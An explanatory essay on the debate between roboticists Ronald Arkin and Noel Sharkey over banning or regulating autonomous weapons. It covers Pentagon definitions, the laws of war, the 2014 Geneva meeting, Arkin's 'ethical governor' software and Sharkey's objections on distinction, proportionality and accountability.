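# The Arkin–Sharkey debate on banning or regulating autonomous weapons

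## What the dispute is about and how it began

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each shot. Governments, lawyers and engineers have argued since the late 2000s over whether to ban such weapons, and the best-known version of the argument is between two roboticists. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues that a ban now would be premature because robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield argues that machines cannot make the judgements those laws require, and he wants states to forbid machines to choose human targets. The two debated before diplomats in Geneva in May 2014, on the opening day of the first multilateral meeting about such weapons.

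Arkin and Sharkey both accept that the laws of war bind whoever deploys a robot, and both thought the robots of their day fell short of what those laws require. They disagree about whether engineering could fix this and what states should do in the meantime.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

Governments have never agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, found no agreed definition in international forums. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), different groups use the same words for different machines.

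The nearest thing to a standard definition comes from the US Department of Defense. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Engaging a target means using force against it, and selecting one, in the directive's sense, means choosing a particular target or group of targets for attack. A weapon can therefore steer itself, track a target and time its own shot and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as a person chose what it would hit.

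That test excludes the familiar armed drone because a pilot, perhaps on another continent, watches the camera feed, picks the target and releases the missile. Human Rights Watch (2023) accordingly lists remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons. If the radio link fails, the 2012 rules prohibit a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from attacking targets that no authorised person had selected.

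The department also classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if its software only recommends targets. The software may sift sensor data, flag a vehicle and rank it above others, as long as a person decides what to strike. It is less certain how much that decision amounts to when the recommendations come quickly. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move too fast for people to authenticate (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). For this reason, two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, propose in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition of an autonomous weapon also cover software that commands munitions, once that software can select and engage targets without an operator.

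Two older weapons show what the definition covers. The Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that navies mount on warships as a last defence against incoming missiles. A missile skimming the sea leaves the crew only seconds to react, so they can switch the gun to automatic. Its radar and computer then find, track and fire on whatever approaches in a threatening way. A sailor can stop the gun, but nobody chooses the individual missile it fires on. Under the directive, this is a human-supervised autonomous weapon system. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, cited the Phalanx as an example of autonomy that the department had used for decades, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

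The Harpy, an Israeli munition, is harder to classify. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there, listens for radar emissions and dives into the source. The operators choose the type of target and the area to search, and the Harpy's classification depends on whether that amounts to selecting the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, as revised in January 2023, counts a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks as a "specific target group", but not a type of target, so the Harpy is autonomous under that wording. It also works far from its operators, and its seeker detects radar signals but not who is standing beside the antenna.

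Neither weapon targets people as such. Sharkey wants to ban machines that choose human beings as targets, which would still allow many existing weapons. A ban on everything the Pentagon calls autonomous would go further and remove the Phalanx from the world's warships.

### What the directive permits

The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although people inside and outside the Pentagon have misread it. A former official whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision recalled in War on the Rocks, a defence website, that many in the department believed the original banned such weapons, while advocacy groups suspected the department had a hidden stockpile of killer robots.

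The 2012 text sorted weapons by the approval they needed. Semi-autonomous weapons went through ordinary procurement. So did supervised autonomous weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, such as the Phalanx, as long as they did not select humans as targets. Autonomous systems that applied non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for instance by jamming it, also went through ordinary procurement. Any other weapon needed the consent of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon had not forbidden robots that pick out enemy soldiers and shoot them, the machines Arkin and Sharkey disagree about, but they would have fallen into this last group.

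The 2023 revision kept this structure. It changed "a human operator" to "an operator" in the definition, though the glossary still defines an operator as a person. The drafters widened the exemption for defensive weapons to cover the protection of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, but limited the exemption to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) describes the revision as the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. Human Rights Watch saw no radical change and called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

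In June 2026, in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the department met it, so the latest confirmed wording is from 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House Armed Services Committee also approved a defence bill in June that would require the Pentagon to revise the directive. A Senate draft covers similar ground in more detail, but its final passage is uncertain.

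### The rules such a weapon would have to obey

Arkin and Sharkey both judge robots by international humanitarian law (IHL), the formal name for the laws of war. Four of its rules recur throughout their argument. Suppose an army posts an armed ground robot at a bridge outside a village to keep enemy troops from crossing.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, not civilians. If an enemy soldier with a rifle and a farmer with a long-handled spade come down a road at dusk, a robot may fire only on the soldier.

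The soldier takes cover against the wall of a house with a family inside. The rule of proportionality now applies, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A shell would stop one soldier and might kill five civilians. The law gives no formula for comparing the two, and a commander's answer would depend on how important the bridge is that evening.

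Then a bullet hits the soldier, who drops the rifle and lies helpless in the road. He is still wearing the uniform he had on a minute earlier, when he was a lawful target, but he is now *hors de combat*, which means out of the fight through wounds, surrender or capture. The law protects anyone in that position from attack as long as they do nothing hostile.

The fourth rule applies long before the robot is used. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of the bridge robot would have to find out how it would treat the farmer, the family and the wounded man. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon requires its own legal reviews. Under the 2012 directive, the deputy secretary could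 waive the other conditions of senior approval in an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

### From the first papers to a campaign

The US Army Research Office funded the work behind Arkin's 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, which he expanded into a book in 2009. In it he designed control software for an armed robot, including an "ethical governor" that blocks the use of force unless coded legal rules permit it.

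Sharkey, known to British television viewers as a judge on *Robot Wars*, called in the *Guardian* in August 2007 for international legislation on autonomous robots in war before an arms race made it too late. In papers of 2008 and 2009 he developed this warning into a legal argument that relied heavily on distinction and proportionality. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. ICRAC is separate from the similarly named and much older International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

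The dispute remained largely among academics for about three years, then became a matter of public policy within one week in November 2012. On 19 November Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. On 21 November Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed Directive 3000.09, which allowed American development to go ahead, subject to the approvals described above.

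Two law professors, Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia, joined the debate at about the same time. They wrote an essay on robot soldiers for the journal *Policy Review* and then, in 2013, a longer paper for the Hoover Institution, in which they argued that a ban won't work but the laws of war can. They side with Arkin against a ban, but their case relies much less than his on optimism about robotics. They want states to build up standards gradually, through weapons reviews and national policy, as the machines develop.

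In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations, including ICRAC, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. That spring Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended national moratoria, which states could later lift, rather than the ban the campaign demanded. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states restrict particular arms by consensus, agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following spring.

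### The Geneva debate of May 2014

The four-day meeting opened on 13 May with a debate between Arkin and Sharkey, according to Siegel's *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN* (2014). *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*, an archive that the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will maintains, lists the debate as "The pros and cons of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems), a title that does not mention a ban. The organisers placed the debate in a session on technical issues, alongside talks by the French roboticist Raja Chatila on the concept of autonomy and by Scharre on existing weapons.

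It is much harder to establish what the two men said that day. The archive's programme lists the debate but gives no text of it. Siegel, writing the day after, could not find a video and sent readers to a two-part podcast on robot ethics and to articles that the UN had distributed beforehand. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' report on the week, *Nations confront killer robots challenge*, does not mention the debate. Since none of these is a full record, the safest guide is what each man had already published. Arkin had written that soldiers under stress commit atrocities and that machines might in time kill fewer non-combatants, so a ban was premature. Sharkey had written that no available machine could reliably tell a civilian from a combatant or weigh proportionality, so a person must choose the target.

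For the same reason, it is impossible to tell from these reports whether the debate changed any delegation's mind. They do show where governments stood by the end of the week, though the fullest report comes from a party to the dispute. The campaigners counted 87 participating countries, five of which called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Many more, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, wanted "meaningful human control" over attacks, a standard under which a person must have real influence over each use of force. The American delegation spoke of "appropriate" human involvement. The same word appears in the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it leaves room to argue that the appropriate level is low in some kinds of fighting. Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of such weapons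 as desirable. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that no other country defended them with any vigour.

Sharkey's insistence on human control had wide support at the meeting, but few participants backed his proposed ban. Participants also heard Anderson and Waxman's alternative. Waxman spoke on Article 36 in the legal session, and enough delegations discussed weapons reviews that the campaigners welcomed the interest, though they insisted that reviews alone would not be enough.

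The meeting produced no formal outcome. Its French chair, Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, circulated a four-page summary. On the last morning, 24 countries spoke about what to do next, and none objected to continuing the discussions. The CCW's members have continued to discuss the subject in Geneva since.

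## Arkin's argument that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

Arkin never expected a robot to behave perfectly in war. The claim he made in 2010, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, was comparative: soldiers behave badly enough that a machine with many faults could still do better. He does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Soldiers break the laws of war at a rate that training has not removed.
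2. Engineers could build machines that break those laws less often, at least in narrow situations.
3. Fewer violations mean fewer civilian deaths.
4. So states should not ban research on such machines, and if the research succeeds, armies may have a duty to use them.

Arkin calls the restriction in the second premise "bounded morality". A machine has to meet moral standards only in the situations its designers built it for. For instance, a robot guarding an evacuated stretch of front line would seldom have to tell civilians from combatants.

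### How soldiers behaved in Iraq

Arkin relied heavily on a survey of American troops in Iraq for his first premise. The Army Surgeon General's office sent its fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) there in 2006 at the request of the coalition's commanding general, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). Between 28 August and 3 October, the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines anonymously and held focus groups. Earlier teams had studied mental health, but this one also examined how troops treated civilians so that the Army could improve its ethics training, according to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007).

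About one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to damaging Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking a non-combatant, when it was not necessary. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and more than a third of each group would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life, according to Wood's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (2007). Arkin also lists the finding that 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

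Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines surveyed said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. Published accounts differ on how many would report the gravest case, the injuring or killing of an innocent non-combatant. Arkin gives 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines, while *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44% for soldiers in the same survey. On either figure, at least 45% of soldiers did not say they would report it.

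Major General Gale Pollock, then the acting surgeon general, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and credited their leaders and training. That may be true of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted mistreating people or property.

Still, MHAT IV does not supply the rate the first premise needs. Its figures on conduct cover insults, broken property, blows and bent rules of engagement (a force's orders on when its troops may fire). Its figures on killing cover only whether a soldier would report it. Both sets of figures count soldiers, whereas a comparison with robots would need a count of violations per attack. The troops surveyed were also fighting insurgents who lived among civilians. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, written in about 2013, Arkin said that robots for that kind of war were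 not a short-term goal and that he had wars between states in mind. His best evidence of bad behaviour therefore comes from a kind of fighting he did not expect his robots to take over soon.

Sharkey accepts that some soldiers behave unethically. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) pointed out that this does not imply a machine would do better. He wanted money spent instead on finding out where soldiers' moral reasoning fails, and then on better training, closer monitoring and stricter accountability.

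Some evidence supports his remedy. In the winter of 2007–08, an American division in Iraq gave its soldiers 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, in which their own leaders discussed clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers of one brigade who answered a survey before the training with 421 who answered one about three months after it. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

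Those changes are large for about an hour of film clips, and they may overstate the training's effect. The researchers had no untrained group for comparison, so a quieter phase of the deployment could explain part of the fall, and soldiers who had just heard their commanders' views knew which answers were expected. The result still weakens the first premise. The Army had no systematic programme of this kind when MHAT IV visited, so the 2006 figures are weak evidence of what good training can achieve. The premise still holds as literally stated, since 5% still admitted the damage and about four in ten still would not promise to report a comrade.

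### Six reasons to expect better of machines

Arkin gave six reasons for the second premise, including these three. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target, and a commander can sacrifice it. Engineers could give it sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls. It could also operate without the fear and anger that push soldiers towards crimes.

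The fourth reason is that people under stress force new facts into the story they already believe, a habit psychologists call scenario fulfilment. Arkin thinks this is partly why the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Fifth, before it fires, a machine can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, robots working alongside soldiers could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, and soldiers might behave better because they knew they were being watched.

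All six describe what a machine could have. Arkin's laboratory built the ethical governor to show that engineers might turn some of this into working software.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's governor sits between a robot's control software, which proposes actions such as firing a missile, and the robot's weapons. He named it after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. In the version that Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, the governor either allows a proposed lethal action or replaces it with a permissible one, which may be to do nothing.

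Its rules are of two kinds. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement; one of them forbids attacks close to a cultural landmark. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, for example an order to attack enemy convoys. Programmers write each rule as a logical formula, and the software tests the formulas against a list of facts about the scene. The permission rule amounts to this:

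fire only if T ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P

T is true if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is true if the attack would breach a particular prohibition, each O if a particular obligation applies, and P if the expected collateral damage is acceptable. The robot may not fire if the attack would breach any prohibition or if no obligation applies. The second condition makes the rule stricter than the law, since a soldier may attack a lawful target that no order requires him to attack. The software applies these tests only after people have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies him as *hors de combat* and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

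The proportionality test takes the most computation. The software begins with the most effective weapon and runs through the positions from which it could destroy the target. It discards any position that would breach a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage for the rest, and keeps the least harmful. Then it consults a table that gives the collateral damage allowed for a target's military importance, rated from one to five. The table allows no collateral damage at level one and even high damage at level five. If the best position would still do too much harm, the software tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes the test, the robot does not fire.

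Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation. In one simulated mission from 2009, an uncrewed aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The control software proposes an attack. The convoy is not a forbidden target, and an order to attack convoys applies, so the governor searches for an acceptable release point. It rejects one for a 500-pound bomb because the blast would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. It also rules out damage to the apartment building, because this convoy is not important enough to justify it. It then finds a point that spares both buildings and permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

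In a simpler test, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocks the attack because the programmers had classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and it reports the rule it applied to the human commander.

The simulation took as given nearly everything that makes such a decision hard. The aircraft started with the information that the convoy was an enemy convoy and the building a hospital. The blast radii were hypothetical. The people who filled in the table had already decided how much civilian harm a convoy could justify. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged the largest of these gaps, saying that their research assumed accurate target identification and that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

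### The "guilt" variable

The governor works before a shot. A companion program, the ethical adaptor, works afterwards, and it keeps a running total called guilt. After each attack the robot compares the harm it observes, or that troops nearby report, with the harm it had predicted. If the real harm is greater by more than a set margin, the total rises. Criticism from operators raises it too. Nothing lowers it during a mission, short of an operator's override. The rule at the end is simple:

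IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

V_guilt is the running total of guilt, Max_guilt is the threshold, and P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions open to the robot. When V_guilt exceeds Max_guilt, that set is empty (∅), and the robot cannot fire again until people have reviewed the mission, though it can still do reconnaissance. Lower thresholds disable more destructive weapons, such as bombs, before the robot's gun.

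One test shows what the number measures. A simulated helicopter bombs an enemy unit and predicts no civilian harm, but the bomb kills two non-combatants and badly damages a building. Each death adds one point, underestimating the casualties adds 50, and underestimating the structural damage adds 25. Multiplying the total of 77 by 0.75, the factor for a mission of medium importance, gives about 58 out of a maximum of 100. This calculation leaves out any criticism from the operator and a threshold specific to each robot.

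The two deaths account for 2 of the 77 points. Had the robot predicted them correctly, its self-assessment would have added no points. The same error also adds fewer points on missions of greater military importance, because they use a smaller factor. Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily and warned against using them in real missions, but different weights would not change the trigger for the calculation, which is a wrong prediction.

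### Sharkey's criticism of the governor and its vocabulary

Sharkey calls the governor a back-end system, meaning that it works entirely on information from systems that others have yet to develop. By itself it cannot distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". He goes too far when he adds that it has no inference engine, because the prototype did draw logical inferences from its rules. But those inferences offer no protection when the information is false. If the camera system labels a farmer's spade as a rifle, the governor will apply its rule for armed men to the farmer.

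There was little dispute about the state of the prototype. In 2010 Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" and listed the perception needed to tell combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. Around 2013 he described the work as "baby-steps", far from anything an army could field, but he saw no fundamental scientific barrier. Sharkey doubted that machines would ever apply distinction and proportionality as well as people do, and he thought it reckless to assume in planning that they would.

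Sharkey also objects to the terminology. He borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for programmers' habit of naming code after what they hope it will do. Sharkey gives the example of a care-home owner who turns down the heating to save money, causing elderly residents to suffer hypothermia. The law then requires the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because the people who required it made the moral decision and the device carries it out. Sharkey thinks the guilt variable works in much the same way, since something switches off when a number reaches a limit. He suggests calling it a "weapons disabler", and he thinks it makes no sense to call any machine "humane".

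Arkin and colleagues state in a footnote that the robot does not feel guilt as a human might, but in the same article they contend that a robot which strictly obeys the laws of war "does indeed exhibit compassion". Sharkey had mocked an earlier version of that claim by calling his refrigerator compassionate because it had never stopped his children from taking food. He is right to object to the language and to worry that lawmakers who read about guilty and compassionate robots will overestimate them. But the second premise does not depend on that language. The thermostat keeps the residents warm whether or not anyone calls it ethical, and a weapons disabler might save civilians whatever it is called. The missing perception is a much more serious problem for Arkin's case.

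### Why fewer violations could still mean more deaths

Even if the engineers succeed, the third premise does not follow, because the number of civilian deaths depends on the number of attacks as well as on how lawful each one is. Lawful attacks also kill civilians, such as the people in the taxi. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Soldiers | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 3,000 |
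| Share that break the law | 4% | 1% |
| Unlawful attacks | 40 | 30 |
| Deaths in unlawful attacks (3 each) | 120 | 90 |
| Deaths in lawful attacks (0.1 each) | 96 | 297 |
| Total civilian deaths | 216 | 387 |

The robots break the law less often per attack and fewer times in total, but more civilians die. They kill about 40% fewer civilians per attack, so total civilian deaths rise if the number of attacks grows by more than about two-thirds.

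The usual argument that autonomous weapons would lead to more attacks is that leaders go to war more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), includes an online survey in which 69% of respondents thought robots would make wars easier to start. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the result is unlikely to reflect hostility to them, but the survey measured opinion rather than how governments behave. Arkin acknowledged the objection and wrote that he had answered it elsewhere. He also listed the benefits that armed forces expect from such machines, including force multiplication, longer reach and faster response, all of which make it easier to carry out more attacks.

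Anderson and Waxman, two lawyers who sided with Arkin against a ban, reply on moral grounds. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they warn that a ban risks giving up forms of automation that could make force more precise and less harmful to nearby civilians. They argue that withholding a safer weapon to keep leaders afraid of war uses the people endangered by the war as hostages. This argument has some force, since few people would take body armour from soldiers to make their government more cautious. But it assumes that the weapon is safer overall, and in the table the robots would cause 171 more deaths. Opposing them for that reason does not use anyone as a hostage.

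### Which soldier is the right comparison

Arkin's standard for success is a robot that obeys the laws of war better than human soldiers do, without doing its mission worse. Many people would ask for more, since 66% of respondents in his survey wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. Another difficulty is that he compares future robots, with sensors and data links that don't yet exist, to soldiers with today's equipment. Radar that sees through walls could also feed a soldier's screen. Software that finds a hospital inside a blast radius could also warn a pilot or lock the pilot's weapon, and Arkin's own project was meant to give commanders such warnings. Anderson and Waxman describe a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry, looks for the signatures of enemy weapons and leaves the decision to fire to a human operator. They think it might help soldiers tell threats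 from civilians.

Several of the six reasons lose their force when the robot is compared with a soldier who has that help. Both can use the sensors and most of the data processing. The soldier's remotely controlled robot doesn't need to protect itself either, because an army can sacrifice it as easily as an autonomous one. A camera can monitor the troops. Arkin could still point to anger and scenario fulfilment, and he notes that abuses also occur with remotely piloted drones, so distance and good cameras do not eliminate human failings. He could also point to speed. Anderson and Waxman observe that an enemy may jam the link to an operator, or the link may be too slow, leaving no assisted human to make the decision. They cite missile defence, where speed matters and there are usually few civilians.

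Which soldiers the robots are compared with matters most for Arkin's claim that there could be a duty to use these machines. He likens this duty to the moral imperative that, by his account, Human Rights Watch saw in using precision-guided weapons in cities. Such an imperative depends on the alternatives an army has, so a robot that outperformed the troops surveyed in MHAT IV but not a well-trained soldier with the same sensors would create no duty to use it. His case against banning research requires only a reasonable chance that the work will protect civilians, and he could make it while supporting a moratorium on deployment.

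## Sharkey's argument that machines should not choose human targets

In his 2012 article, Sharkey gave three legal reasons why a machine should not choose whom to kill, none of which depends on soldiers behaving well. It cannot tell civilians from combatants, it cannot judge whether an attack is worth the civilian harm, and when it kills the wrong person, it is hard to say who should be held responsible. He presented the first two claims as a scientist's estimate and conceded in a footnote that an unforeseen breakthrough might change his mind.

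### Telling civilians from combatants

Sharkey thinks robots lack three things they need to distinguish civilians from combatants: adequate sensors, a definition they can be programmed with, and the common sense to understand a situation. The cameras, infrared sensors and lasers of 2012 might show that something was a human being, but not much more, and British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. A programmer has to spell out every step, but the Geneva Convention of 1949 relies on common sense, and the Protocol of 1977 defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that dives on radars, checks each signal against a database of friendly ones but cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

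The missing definition is a bigger obstacle because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) reviews the Red Cross committee's guidance on when this happens. The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or property. It must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. A villager who shoots at a soldier to stop an unlawful attack on her family does not meet the last condition, so she keeps her protection. A guerrilla firing from the next window meets all three, but a sensor that detects gunfire would register the same thing from both.

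Anderson and Waxman, who do not claim that machines can draw this line, reply that a weapon need not cope with every setting to be lawful. The law forbids a weapon as inherently indiscriminate only if nobody can aim it at a specific target. Otherwise its lawfulness depends on where and how a military uses it, so a system that would be unlawful in street fighting might be lawful against submarines. They expect responsible states to give early systems hard rules. For instance, a weapon might have to hold its fire or defer to an operator whenever it detects a human within a set distance of the target.

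Such a rule requires a weapon to detect whether a person is present, which Sharkey accepts sensors may be able to do, rather than whether that person is a civilian, which machines do badly. It would not help the Harpy, whose seeker detects only radar, or protect children inside the school, where the sensor cannot see them. It would work well for undersea warfare or missile defence. But a weapon that holds its fire whenever a human is near cannot target people, and Sharkey wants to ban the machines that do. The lawyers' example is therefore an argument against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but it does little to weaken his argument for a narrower ban.

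Anderson and Waxman also expect someone to build and sell a weapon that attacks whatever is firing in a city full of civilians, with no means of taking them into account. Their own governments would consider such a weapon illegal. Anderson and Waxman warn that weapons like this are much easier to make than lawful ones.

### Weighing civilian deaths against military gain

Arkin had suggested that robots could calculate proportionality better than people. Sharkey answers that this is true only of what he calls the easy problem, which is choosing and aiming the munition that does the least collateral damage. American forces already had software for that, called "bugsplat". In his example of an attack near a school with 200 children in it, good software might pick a bomb that kills 50 children instead of all 200. The hard problem is whether to attack at all. He thinks only an accountable commander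 can decide that, because the decision is qualitative and depends on experience and the situation at the time.

Anderson and Waxman outline a program that would estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, subtract one from the other, and compare the result with a standard of what counts as excessive. They admit that engineers are a long way from doing this well among civilians. But they point out that human judgements of proportionality are also probabilistic, and that armies can set a machine's thresholds cautiously, for example by letting it fire only when it expects almost no collateral damage and a large military gain.

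A cautious threshold deals with Sharkey's school example, since the machine would not fire. It is a weaker answer to his general point. Suppose software estimates a 5% chance that ten civilians are in a building, so the expected number of deaths is 0.5. A better sensor could improve that estimate, but no sensor could establish whether half an expected death is excessive for destroying one lorry. Somebody has to decide that, and in practice people would do so in advance, as they did when they filled in the table for Arkin's ethical governor.

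A decision made in advance can become wrong when the situation changes. If the enemy withdraws from the village at noon, destroying the lorry at one o'clock may gain nothing, and then any civilian death would be excessive. A human gunner who knew this would stop, but a weapon still using values set that morning would attack unless someone recalled it or its programmers had given it a time limit. The cautious threshold, like the hard rules for distinction, is therefore most convincing for short missions in empty places.

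### Who answers for a wrongful killing

A robot is not a moral agent, so there is no point in putting it on trial. Sharkey considers who could be held responsible instead. Some people would blame the commander who sent the robot, but the fault could lie with whoever programmed the mission, the manufacturer, or the senior staff and politicians who chose to deploy it. Any of them could also claim that someone had tampered with the machine. Sharkey concludes that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability is not a moral option.

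Robert Sparrow, another founder of ICRAC, extended this argument in 2007 using the case of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, set out his reasoning as a trilemma. The designers are not responsible, because they built a machine that learns and acts in ways they cannot predict. The commander is not responsible for a machine that departs from its orders, any more than for a disobedient subordinate, and no one can punish the machine.

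Sparrow likened such machines to child soldiers, who in his view are competent enough to relieve others of responsibility but not competent enough to bear it themselves. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison to argue against him. A child with a rifle may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed the child are, because they gave a weapon to someone unfit to use it. An army that deployed a machine unfit to choose targets would be responsible for the same reason. Arkin treats robots like any other weapon because they have no moral agency. He also holds that a human must always bear responsibility for their use, whether a scientist, an industrialist, a policymaker, a commander or a soldier.

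Even if someone is always responsible for a system, that person may not be to blame for what it does. Simpson and Müller say that nobody is at fault if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge built to a proper standard. They accept that something similar could happen with robots. If regulators had justifiably approved a machine that attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, there might be nobody to blame or punish for that one death, though the state might owe the family compensation.

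Anderson and Waxman think it is a mistake to look for a defendant. They argue that the laws of war protect people mainly by binding each side as a whole, through its planning, rules of engagement and weapons reviews, and that trying individuals is only one way to enforce those laws. They would not give up a weapon that reduced harm just to ensure that someone could always be held accountable. They add that programmers' value judgements may face closer scrutiny than a soldier's, because the code records them.

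Sharkey had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Without accountability to enforce the rules, he wrote, many more civilians could be in danger. Which side is right depends on whether anyone holds states to account. If a state can hide the results of its own inquiries, collective responsibility does little to deter it. But soldiers who kill civilians by honest mistake often go unpunished too. The loss of accountability is clearest in cases like Sparrow's, in which a machine attacks a surrendering column. A court could convict a human pilot of a war crime for such an attack, but might find that nobody behind the machine had intended the killing.

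### What machines can recognise now

In 2012 Sharkey thought machines might gain some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years, but it took far less time. He also suspected that human-level discrimination with common sense might be computationally intractable. Large language models have made that harder to believe, although a machine that can reason about a written description of a battle cannot necessarily interpret a camera feed during one.

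Published measurements of targeting software are scarce and old. The best-known figures are for the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, built by the American company Palantir. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated these figures in March 2026, but they come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they do not show how accurate the current models are. They support Sharkey's view of the technology as it stood then. They measure how well the software recognizes objects, which is easier than telling a civilian from a combatant. A single accuracy rate also combines errors that harm no civilian, such as missing a tank, with errors that could, such as mistaking a bus for a tank.

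The war in Ukraine offers more recent evidence, though little of it is quantitative. Ukrainian forces increasingly use drones that can finish an attack after Russian jamming has cut the link to the operator, according to an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). Anderson and Waxman predicted in 2013 that jamming would push armies in this direction. Мартищенко's report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), quotes a description of software that marks a target a kilometre away which the pilot may not see.

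Whether a human made the decision depends on what happened before the link failed. If the pilot had already chosen the vehicle, the drone was carrying out a human decision, and the Pentagon's directive would class it as semi-autonomous. If the drone found a target after losing contact, it was an autonomous weapon. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to an operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, likewise describes full autonomy as a goal the two sides are racing towards.

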